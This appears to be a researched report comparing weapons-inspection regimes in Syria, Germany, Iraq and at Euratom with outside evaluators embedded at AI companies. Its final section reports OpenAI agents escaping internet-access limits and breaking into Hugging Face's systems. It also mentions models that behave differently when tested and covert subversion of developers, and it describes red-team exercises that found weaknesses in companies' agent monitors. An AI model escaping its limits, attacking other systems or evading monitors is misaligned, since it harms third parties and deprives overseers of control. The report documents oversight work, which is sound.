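Governments also worry about having to accept such inspections themselves. The US law implementing the convention lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, although the convention allows no such refusal. If the United States demanded access elsewhere, the other country could reply that the United States claims a right to refuse inspections itself. Members also have less confrontational options. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent in 2020, 45 members put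 formal questions to Russia under the convention's consultation rules. Russia denied responsibility and gave no satisfactory explanation, but no member requested an inspection.

Each year without a request probably makes the first one harder to make, because other members would see it as a more hostile act. The possibility of an inspection may deter cheating, as supporters of the rule argue, but the absence of requests cannot show that it does. A government considering a violation can see that no member has been willing to request an inspection in nearly 30 years.

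### Routine visits and declared stockpiles

The OPCW's routine inspections are in one sense more automatic than its challenge inspections, because no government has to accuse anyone. Members declare chemical plants that make or use certain substances, and the OPCW chooses which to visit. Notice ranges from 24 hours for the few facilities allowed to handle chemical warfare agents to five days for ordinary industrial plants. Inspectors check that the plant matches its declaration and look for signs of banned chemicals.

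Before the COVID-19 pandemic, inspectors made about 240 industry visits a year among nearly 5,000 plants open to inspection, so most plants could expect many years between visits. The programme discourages companies and governments from misusing declared plants and has accustomed the chemical industry to inspectors, but it does not give inspectors access to secret plants.

The best results came from stockpiles that governments had declared and agreed to destroy. Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, most of it Russian or American. Inspectors stayed at the destruction plants during operations and checked what went in. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in July 2023.

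Both countries missed their deadlines by years. The convention required them to finish by 2007, with a possible extension to 2012. In 2011 its members voted 101 to one, with Iran opposed, to let the late countries continue under closer reporting. An automatic penalty might have done harm. Destroying nerve agents safely was slow and expensive, the inspectors could see that the work was continuing, and a punished government might have become less willing to admit them.

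Russia's case shows the risk of reading too much into the total. British investigators blamed Russian agents for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Inspectors had verified what Russia showed them, and the convention's tool for looking further was a challenge inspection.

### Syria before and after Assad

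Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States had threatened air strikes, and Russia persuaded President Bashar al-Assad to give up his chemical weapons instead. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had carried the last of them out of the country by June 2014, during a civil war. The threat of force combined with inspection succeeded here without a reverse vote.

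In its 2013 decision on Syria, the OPCW created a milder substitute for the challenge inspection. Any member could name a suspected site, and inspectors would visit it unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or consultations resolved the matter. The accusing member faced fewer formalities, but inspectors still relied on governments to tell them where to look and on Syria to keep them safe.

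Syria's declaration had serious gaps. An OPCW team that began examining it in 2014 raised 26 issues and had settled only seven by the time Assad fell. Syria kept changing its account as inspectors confronted it with new evidence, including traces of nerve agents at places where it had declared none. Chemical attacks also continued, many of them with chlorine, which countries may possess for industrial use but may not use as a weapon.

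In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW to identify who was responsible for these attacks. The investigation blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The Council had decided in 2013 that it would impose measures if Syria broke its commitments, but it had not specified the measures or made them automatic. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. Russia then vetoed repeated attempts to extend the investigation, which ended that November.

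A snapback rule would have made those first vetoes useless, but Russia would have been very unlikely to accept a rule that could expose an ally to new penalties. In Iran's case, Russia had agreed only to the return of sanctions it had already supported.

The OPCW's members found a way to act without the Security Council, but it did not lead to a strong penalty. In 2018 they voted to let the OPCW identify attackers itself. Its new team blamed the Syrian air force for attacks on the town of Ltamenah, and the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used there and resolve the gaps in its declaration. Syria did neither. In April 2021 the conference of all members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, the first time it had done this to any member. Assad still kept whatever weapons he had left.

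Access in Syria improved only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government invited inspectors to Damascus within weeks, and the OPCW estimated that they might need to examine more than 100 suspected sites. In July 2026, OPCW members restored Syria's voting rights because of a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

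Destruction began soon afterwards. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that the OPCW confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014. Hammoud's *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (2026) says Assad's government had never declared the weapons that Syria is now destroying. Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026) reports that in late November Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW verification. Hammoud and Shatta write for Syria's state news agency, which has an interest in making the new government look cooperative. But the OPCW's head praised that cooperation in the same week, and publicity alone would not easily explain the destruction of undeclared weapons.

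Syria's new government has good reasons to let inspectors in. It wants foreign money and recognition, and the weapons are evidence against its enemies rather than itself. The inspectors are using much the same legal rights they had under Assad.

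## What changed when inspectors could destroy weapons or take over a plant?

Inspectors in Syria could not see most of what they wanted until a new government took power. Three other regimes gave inspectors, or the body that sent them, the legal power to act against an unwilling party. After the First World War, an Allied commission took away most of Germany's heavy weapons. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors destroyed Iraqi chemical weapons and missiles. In 1990, the European Commission put its own administrators into a German nuclear fuel company. The inspectors in Germany and Iraq destroyed a great deal, but their authority came from foreign armies and sanctions. The European Commission relied on courts and a willing host government, and it has taken over a plant only once.

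### Disarming Germany after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles, which took effect in January 1920, cut Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft and poison gas. Officers from the victorious powers formed the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, which supervised the army's disarmament. The treaty articles in the US State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control* empowered the commission to "take delivery" of surplus weapons, choose where Germany would hand them over and supervise their destruction. Germany also had to provide any document the commission thought necessary. According to Time's *Momentous Transition*, about 200 Allied officers worked in Germany for seven years, which cost Germany $15 million.

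The commission oversaw the destruction of about 33,000 artillery pieces, 87,000 machine guns and more than four million rifles and carbines. It also destroyed the tools for making more. In Patea & Waverley Press' *Disarming Germany* (1925), General Morgan, a British member, described how inspectors at Krupp's arsenal had thousands of gauges and tens of thousands of jigs destroyed. Factories needed these tools to make identical parts in large numbers.

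Morgan also described the resistance. Revolver shots narrowly missed some officers. Soldiers at one barracks threw stones at inspectors, and soldiers at another threw hot soup. At Stettin, the police threw two officers down the steps of the barracks they had come to inspect.

The threat of Allied force helped the inspectors at first. At a conference in Spa in July 1920, the Allies threatened to occupy more German territory if Germany missed its disarmament deadlines, and Germany handed over weapons faster. But in January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, over unpaid reparations. In response, Germany stopped cooperating with the commission, and full inspections did not resume until September 1924, even though the dispute had little to do with weapons.

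When the inspectors returned, they found 113,000 unfinished barrels for rifles and 17,000 for machine guns at a factory in Wittenau, near Berlin. They also reported that Germany was secretly giving young men military training. The commission argued that the obstruction was itself strong evidence of a breach. It kept some other evidence secret to protect Germans who had reported violations.

### Why the Allies stayed in Cologne

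Allied troops occupied the Rhineland in three zones. The treaty promised that they would leave the northern zone, around Cologne, after five years if Germany met its obligations. On 5 January 1925, five days before the five years were up, the Allies told Germany that the troops would stay because of what the inspectors had found.

In June the Allies sent Germany a note listing violations to correct. The Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925) reported that they based the note on the commission's findings. Germany met some of the demands and promised to meet most of the others. The troops began to leave Cologne in December 1925, on the day the Allies and Germany signed the Locarno treaties, which guaranteed Germany's western borders. They were gone by the end of January 1926, although the inspectors still had unsettled complaints.

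The findings therefore led to about another year of occupation and some concessions from Germany. But the Allied governments decided when Germany had done enough, and by late 1925 they cared more about a general settlement than about the remaining violations.

The commission left Germany on 31 January 1927, under an agreement the Allies and Germany had reached the month before. A compromise in the final talks let Germany keep some of its eastern fortifications, according to the newspaper report *Historic Scene*. The Allies sent the commission's final report to the League of Nations that July. More than six years later, Anthony Eden told the British Parliament that the report was still in the League's archives and that publishing it was up to the League (Hansard (1933)).

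A Belgian senator published parts of the report within days. The newspaper article *Germany's Obligations* quotes its findings that Germany had hidden arms, militarised its police and trained its army with the ultimate aim of preparing for war. The governments that received the report had already agreed to withdraw the inspectors. The League could still order investigations in Germany by majority vote, but it never did.

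Germany had begun to evade the treaty long before the inspectors left. Under a secret agreement, its officers practised with banned heavy weapons in the Soviet Union, beyond the commission's reach. The treaty also helped Germany by requiring soldiers to serve for 12 years. TribLive's opinion column *What arms inspections wrought* points out that this produced a small army of men trained to lead a much larger one.

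The inspections failed to destroy German militarism, as the column concludes, but no inspector could have destroyed it. The commission left Germany without most of the heavy weapons it would need for a major war, and Hitler's government had to spend years replacing them. Hitler announced conscription in March 1935 and sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland a year later. Britain and France could see both violations without inspectors, but they used force against neither. The commission's departure made secret rearmament easier, but the open rearmament that followed was mainly due to Britain and France's failure to respond.

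### What the Security Council let inspectors do in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) shared the work in Iraq with the IAEA, which dealt with nuclear weapons. Iraq was banned from having missiles with a range of more than 150 km. The Security Council strengthened the inspectors' powers several times, usually after Iraq had resisted them.

| Resolution | Date | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| 687 | April 1991 | Inspect declared and undeclared sites; destroy, remove or disable banned weapons and the plants that made them |
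| 707 | August 1991 | Enter any site and use aircraft; Iraq must stop all nuclear work except uses of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry |
| 715 | October 1991 | Monitor factories and laboratories indefinitely, to stop Iraq from rebuilding its weapons |
| 1051 | March 1996 | Track Iraq's imports of equipment that could have military uses |
| 1441 | November 2002 | Enter presidential sites without notice and freeze all movement in and around a site |

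The last of these gave inspectors real authority to halt activity, though only briefly. They could declare an exclusion zone in which Iraq had to suspend ground and air traffic, so that nobody could remove anything before the inspectors arrived.

Resolution 687 also gave Iraq a reason to cooperate, because Iraq could not freely export oil until the Council agreed that it had disarmed. As with snapback in the later Iran deal, any permanent member could use its veto to keep the sanctions in place. UNSCOM's reports were the main evidence on whether Iraq had done enough. In March 1997, however, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. Iraq then had much less to gain from satisfying the inspectors.

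### The car park and the weapons

Iraq accepted Resolution 687 three days after the Council adopted it, but soon began obstructing the inspectors. In June 1991 Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from vehicles they wanted to examine, according to a White House list of Iraqi obstruction. On 6 September Iraq blocked the first team that planned to use helicopters.

Later that month, IAEA inspectors in Baghdad found a large collection of documents on Iraq's efforts to build a nuclear weapon. The United Nations' *UNSCOM*, a chronology of the inspections, says that Iraqi officials confiscated some of the papers. The inspectors refused to give up a second set, and Iraq would not let them leave with it. They stayed in the site's car park for four days before leaving with the documents. The American broadcaster PBS says that Iraq released the inspectors only after the Security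 Council threatened force.

The inspectors had a legal right to those papers, but they could not have left the car park without the threat. The threat was credible because the war had ended seven months earlier and American forces were still in the region.

Similar threats kept the destruction going. In early 1992 Iraq refused to destroy equipment for making missiles, then gave in after the Council warned it of serious consequences. A specialised UNSCOM group used Iraqi workers to destroy chemical weapons at Muthanna, Iraq's former production site. It finished in June 1994, according to ABC 17 News' *Iraq Weapons Inspections Fast Facts*. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agents, over 3,000 tonnes of precursor chemicals and 48 long-range missiles. President Clinton said in 1998 that inspectors had uncovered and destroyed more of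 Iraq's capacity for such weapons than the Gulf War had.

Iraq also destroyed weapons itself, which caused one of the inspectors' worst problems. In March 1992 it declared another 89 ballistic missiles, as well as chemical weapons, and said it had secretly destroyed most of them the previous summer, although Resolution 687 required it to destroy such weapons under supervision. UNSCOM had to check this claim by digging up fragments and comparing them with incomplete records. Its power to destroy weapons did not help with this, and Iraq never accounted for everything.

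### How inspectors found the biological programme

Iraq first admitted having a biological weapons programme on 1 July 1995. The United Nations chronology attributes this admission to UNSCOM's investigations and "irrefutable evidence". Inspectors had traced Iraqi purchases of many tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than the country's hospitals could use. Many accounts, including Coe and Vaynman's, instead credit the exposure of Iraq's biological weapons to Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes. The Irish Times' *Iraq* also reports that he defected in August 1995 with details of the programme, but that was more than a month after Iraq's admission.

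Inspectors learned of Iraq's biological programme through their own work, but they learned much of the rest because Hussein Kamal defected. Iraq had admitted to making biological agents but not to putting them into weapons. After he left, it admitted that too and led inspectors to more than half a million pages of documents at a farm, claiming that he had hidden them.

Al Hakam, in the desert south-west of Baghdad, was Iraq's main biological weapons production plant. Iraq had told inspectors that it made animal feed, and they had visited it several times. UNSCOM supervised its demolition in May and June 1996. Inspectors with only a right to report could have published the plant's purpose, but Iraq would have kept the buildings and equipment.

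Even then, the inspectors were not assured of access. In June 1996 Iraq barred them from sites they suspected were involved in hiding weapons. On 12 June the Council called this a clear violation and demanded immediate access, but Iraq turned away another team the next day, according to the United Nations chronology. UNSCOM's chairman had to travel to Baghdad to negotiate.

### How the inspections ended in 1998

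In October 1997 Iraq ordered the American members of UNSCOM to leave. It let them return in November after Russia intervened, but the dispute shifted to Saddam's palaces. In February 1998 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated access to eight presidential sites, on condition that diplomats accompanied the inspectors.

Iraq suspended cooperation with the inspections that August and stopped it altogether on 31 October. It backed down in November when American air strikes were about to begin. On 15 December UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. The inspectors left the next day, and the United States and Britain attacked Iraq with aircraft and missiles for four days.

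The attack punished Iraq for obstructing inspectors but ended the inspections, since Iraq refused to let the inspectors back for almost four years. Reports in January 1999 that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy on Saddam made their return harder. UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), tried to avoid the same suspicion by employing its inspectors directly, whereas governments had lent UNSCOM most of its staff.

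### Inspectors and an invasion force

Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, after the United States threatened to invade. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before the UN withdrew its staff on 18 March 2003. The UNMOVIC inspectors found a small number of empty chemical warheads but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The IAEA found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme.

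UNMOVIC found one clear violation. Iraq had declared a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, and its own test data showed that some had flown further than the 150 km limit. In February 2003 a panel of outside experts agreed that the missile broke the limit. Hans Blix, who now led UNMOVIC, wrote to Iraq on 21 February ordering it to start destroying the missiles by 1 March. Iraq started that day, eight days after the order, and had crushed 72 by the time inspectors left. Blix could order the remedy himself in Iraq, whereas in North Korea in 1993 his former agency had spent many months trying to get a finding acted on, without success.

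President Bush called the missiles "the tip of the iceberg". On 7 March Blix told the Security Council that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. The threat of invasion had got the inspectors into Iraq, but the Security Council could not control that threat once they were there. Washington had concluded that Iraq was hiding weapons, and it treated the inspectors' failure to find them as a sign of Iraqi deception.

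After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched for the weapons. The group concluded in its main report of 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed production. It attributed this restraint to Iraq's wish to end the sanctions or its fear of attack if anyone discovered such weapons. It judged that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it had steadily declined. It also found that the loss of Al Hakam had ended Iraq's hope of getting advanced biological weapons quickly.

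These findings support UNSCOM's record, though they don't separate the effect of inspections from the effects of sanctions, bombing and the Gulf War. Both reasons the group gave for Iraq's restraint depended on inspectors, because Iraq would have had less to fear from a hidden stockpile if nobody was likely to find it. Missile work expanded after the inspectors left in 1998, which also suggests their presence mattered.

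The group also attributed part of Iraq's obstruction to Saddam's wish to make Iran, his main enemy, believe that he might still have banned weapons. He needed to convince the inspectors that he had none while leaving Iran in doubt, and he did neither well enough to save himself. More authority for the inspectors would not have resolved this contradiction, but more time might have, since each inspection that found nothing weakened the case for war.

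### When the European Commission took over a fuel company

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, has inspected civilian nuclear plants in what is now the European Union since before the NPT existed. Its inspectors work for the European Commission, the EU's executive, and deal directly with companies.

Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, describes these powers in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). Inspectors have access at all times to all relevant places, data and people, and the treaty does not require advance notice. If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission applies to the President of the EU's Court of Justice, who must decide within three days whether to order it. The Commission must also approve the methods that companies use to reprocess spent fuel. The IAEA has no comparable power over operators.

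Article 83 of the treaty sets out what the Commission can do to a company that breaks the rules. The European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) lists four penalties in order of severity:

- **Warning:** a formal decision that the company has broken the rules.
- **Loss of benefits:** an end to financial or technical assistance.
- **Administration:** up to four months under a person or board that the Commission and the host state choose together.
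- **Loss of material:** removal of some or all of the company's nuclear material.

The last penalty is easier to justify in Europe than elsewhere because the Community nominally owns most nuclear material in the EU, and companies only have the right to use it.

The European Commission imposed administration on Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which ran a fuel plant in Lingen, in north-west Germany. According to the *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990), workers left a pallet of uranium near a storage area for empty containers on 8 May 1990 and forgot it. Three days later another employee saw labels warning of radioactive contents, assumed they were out of date and replaced them with labels marking the containers as empty. A lorry took the containers to Luxembourg airport with 72 others, and a cargo plane flew them to the United States. The company's American parent discovered the uranium on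 15 May during a routine radiation check. The Lingen company told the Commission the next day.

The three boxes held about 147 kg of low-enriched uranium. The seals showed that nobody had removed any, and the Commission accepted that the company had not meant to divert it. The Commission still called the amount significant by weight, although the uranium contained at most about 5 kg of uranium-235 and the IAEA's "significant quantity" for such material is 75 kg. The Commission was more worried that the company had exported uranium without notice and without knowing that it was gone. It ruled out a warning as too mild.

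On 21 August, three administrators took over for four months with Germany's agreement. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 August 1990* (1990) names Etienne Van der Stricht as their head. They could read every document, enter every office and give "any instructions whatsoever" to managers and staff, but only on accounting for nuclear material. The company's owners still ran the rest of the business.

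### What the courts decided

The company appealed on 6 October. Under Article 83, an appeal suspends the penalty unless the Court orders otherwise. The Commission asked for such an order, and the Court granted it on 7 December, two weeks before the four months ran out. The European Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) notes that the company did not oppose keeping the administrators until then. A company that wanted them out could have kept them away from the plant for the two months between the appeal and the order.

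The company argued that the penalty was excessive. It had handled more than 350 uranium shipments from its parent since 1979 without a similar mistake. Officials from the state of Lower Saxony had visited the plant on 29 May and ordered tighter security, and the company had complied. It had also added safeguards of its own, including a radiation check on every load of supposedly empty containers. The company said the Commission could have sent inspectors if it still had doubts.

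The Court upheld the penalty in January 1993. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's summary of the judgment, the Court held that the Commission could punish a breach that was already over. It also said inspectors were not an adequate substitute for administrators, because inspectors could only check the accounts, whereas administrators could prevent a repetition by imposing changes against the managers' will. The company's cooperation did not make the penalty unnecessary, because nobody had shown that its own improvements would have satisfied the Commission.

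The judgment makes a good legal case for the power but gives weaker evidence that the plant needed it. The company said that because it cooperated, the administrators made only some recommendations. The local regulator had acted nearly three months before the administrators arrived. Their clearest contribution was probably to a computerised monitoring system that the Commission wanted them to help set up, but the company said the system would have been running by October anyway.

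The case may have made other companies more careful, though there is no good way to measure that. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin lists eight Article 83 penalties. The other seven, between 1992 and 2006, were warnings: four to British organisations, two to Spanish ones and one to a French one. The Commission did not publish two of them. It has taken over a plant only once in more than 65 years, perhaps because the threat is an effective deterrent or because European nuclear companies have little reason to cheat.

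### What stood behind the inspectors

| Regime | Inspectors' or administrators' main power | What backed it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1920–27 | Take and destroy surplus arms | Occupying troops and threats to occupy more territory | The Allies agreed to withdraw the commission |
| Iraq, 1991–98 | Destroy banned weapons and plants | Sanctions and air strikes | Iraq kept inspectors out after the December bombing |
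| Iraq, 2002–03 | The same, and freeze sites | An invasion force | The force invaded |
| Lingen, 1990 | Instruct a company's staff | German consent and the Court | The four-month limit expired |

Authority helped most when inspectors already knew what they were looking at. They could then take away what the violator had gained, which Iklé noted a diplomatic protest does not do. UNSCOM demolished Iraq's Al Hakam plant, so Iraq could not resume production there simply by expelling the inspectors, as North Korea did with its frozen plants. But when inspectors can destroy what they find, a government has more reason to hide things from them. Germany and Iraq both hid things, and Iraq's secret destruction of its own weapons left doubts that contributed to a war.

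The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to disarm under the INF Treaty, so their inspectors managed without coercive powers. Such powers matter when there is no agreement, but inspectors then need a backer who is prepared to use force for as long as the inspections last and whose other aims do not interfere. The Allies in the Ruhr and the United States in Iraq both had other aims that interfered.

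Lingen is a closer precedent for proposals to let inspectors halt work at AI companies, because the target was a private firm. A firm cannot expel inspectors from the country or threaten to leave a treaty, and a court can hear its complaints. Euratom members must ensure that companies obey the penalties, so the Commission does not need its own police. Nobody has tested the arrangement against a company that refused to comply, or one that its own government wanted to protect. The German government could have stopped the Lingen takeover by refusing to agree on who would run the plant.

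## What can outside evaluators see and do inside AI companies today?

Outside evaluators enter AI companies by invitation, unlike Euratom's inspectors, who enter nuclear plants under a treaty. The evaluators negotiate with each company over what they may see and publish. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was the first group to do this work. It tests what advanced AI models can do and studies how people might lose control of them. In 2026 METR staff worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI. In November they reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. They had no power to make either company stop training or releasing a model.

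### From testing models to entering companies

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models through an API, which let them send tasks and read the answers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations going back to GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. OpenAI also says it has supported independent testing before release since GPT-4.

Evaluators have gained access to more of each model over time. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tested both the final model and a version without the usual safeguards. It could also read the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. But METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its account before publication.

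API tests also leave out much of what matters, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst risks may arise then. Many risks also depend on how well the company monitors and restricts its models. A model may even recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Evaluators using an API are in a similar position to the IAEA inspectors at Tuwaitha, who could check only the buildings that Iraq had declared.

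During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that testing the finished model could not have caught this, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They also shared non-public information about how they controlled AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but could not edit its conclusions.

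An embedded assessment goes further by giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in the company's own offices (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). On-site work lets the company show sensitive systems without sending data elsewhere, and evaluators can ask the people who built a system about unexpected results. The company's main worry is that evaluators will come across trade secrets unrelated to their work, but it may also fear findings that damage its reputation or expose it to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues think supervision, vetting and limits on what evaluators take away can manage these risks, much as managed access does in chemical weapons inspections.

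### The first visits

The first three embedded engagements were short and had narrow aims:

| Company and date | Evaluators | Time | What they examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | One METR employee | Three weeks | Some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents |
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Staff of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group | Six days on site | The agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident |
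| OpenAI, published 22 October 2026 | One METR employee and one from Redwood Research | Three weeks | OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its internal agents |

In the two three-week exercises, evaluators tried to defeat the monitoring systems. Both times they found weaknesses the company had not known about, according to Charnock and colleagues and METR's own summaries. These are the clearest practical results of embedded access so far. The companies had good reason to welcome the findings, because a company that relies on a monitor wants to know how it fails. The exercises resemble the technical work of the INF Treaty's joint commission more than an investigation of a suspected violator.

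The six-day investigation, in which METR and Redwood Research tried to find out why OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, was harder. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and the incident had produced so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They published an account of how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated, but depended on OpenAI for much of the evidence. Charnock and colleagues think this investigation and the March pilot prove that embedded work is feasible, but that both were too small to cover everything that matters for safety.

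### Six evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators whether or not other companies did. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access too. Both companies also made commitments on outside evaluation under a White House accord.

Anthropic was the first to announce details, in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). It said that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic explained that it could not publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious users or competitors. It wanted outsiders to see that evidence and report their conclusions. Its other evaluators include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. They get less access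 than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

A six-member METR team has almost the same access to Anthropic's internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also gave them company computers and a place to work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but the company can require them to redact certain sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

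METR still did at least one other piece of work under the older terms. On 20 October it published a review of what Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report about misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had the right to veto that review and evidently did not use it, but an evaluator that needs permission to publish has a reason to soften its criticism. Under the newer terms, Anthropic can remove evidence from a METR report but cannot stop METR from publishing its verdict.

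### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme a month after Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Each has a separate task:

| Assessor | Staff and time | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
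| Goodfire | Researchers who study models' internal workings | Help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs |
| METR | Two assessments planned | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then test its monitoring again |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. For METR's first assessment, OpenAI will provide samples of the model versions saved during a reinforcement learning run, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and the monitoring records. METR can choose its own priorities within that run, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

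Apollo Research will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use at OpenAI, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the organization's right to explain publicly the limits of its access as an essential part of the pilot.

Goodfire's role is the least like an inspector's. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and that description seems fair. The work could still make models safer, but it will give outsiders less of an independent check.

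Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce's staff will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and the models' raw reasoning. They may also read selected alignment tests, many transcripts from past training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The only consequence of a refusal is that it becomes public, because Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

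OpenAI also reviews and approves the Transluce staff who take part, screening them for security problems and conflicts of interest. The IAEA's 1972 model agreement gives states a similar right to object to individual inspectors. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce, but it covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks.

Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Other researchers criticised the whole programme for the same reason. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them,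 they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The programme falls well short of what Altman promised in September, but it gives evaluators access to training records and internal models, which an API test would not. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether OpenAI means to keep the promise.

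Charnock and colleagues suggest a higher standard. Evaluators would have the same continuous access as employees doing similar work and would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A company could refuse a request only for a specific reason, which it would have to explain to the evaluators. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to this standard than OpenAI's fixed, separate projects.

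### What evaluators may publish

The agreements differ in what a company may keep out of a public report:

| Term | METR's November reports on Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
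| What the evaluator may say about it | That the company redacted something, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Power to halt training or release | None | None | None |

OpenAI's other restrictions could matter as much as redaction. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. So if an engineer describes a problem that left no written trace, OpenAI can keep the details out of the report by refusing to confirm them. Apollo Research may then report the refusal and explain how it limits the report's conclusions.

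Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This conflicts with one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators, which is to examine the internal use that API tests before release tend to miss. The public will learn what Transluce finds in released models, while the complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also raise disputes with the committee. Like the IAEA Board, the committee receives confidential information, but it belongs to the organisation under review.

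OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a weakness that an attacker could exploit, but less sense for a finding about risk that the public needs before the company releases its next model.

None of the evaluators can halt anything, but they can complain to the company's executives or board, or tell the public that they lacked the access they needed. Charnock and colleagues recommend escalating serious unresolved concerns to a government body, but the announced terms don't include this step.

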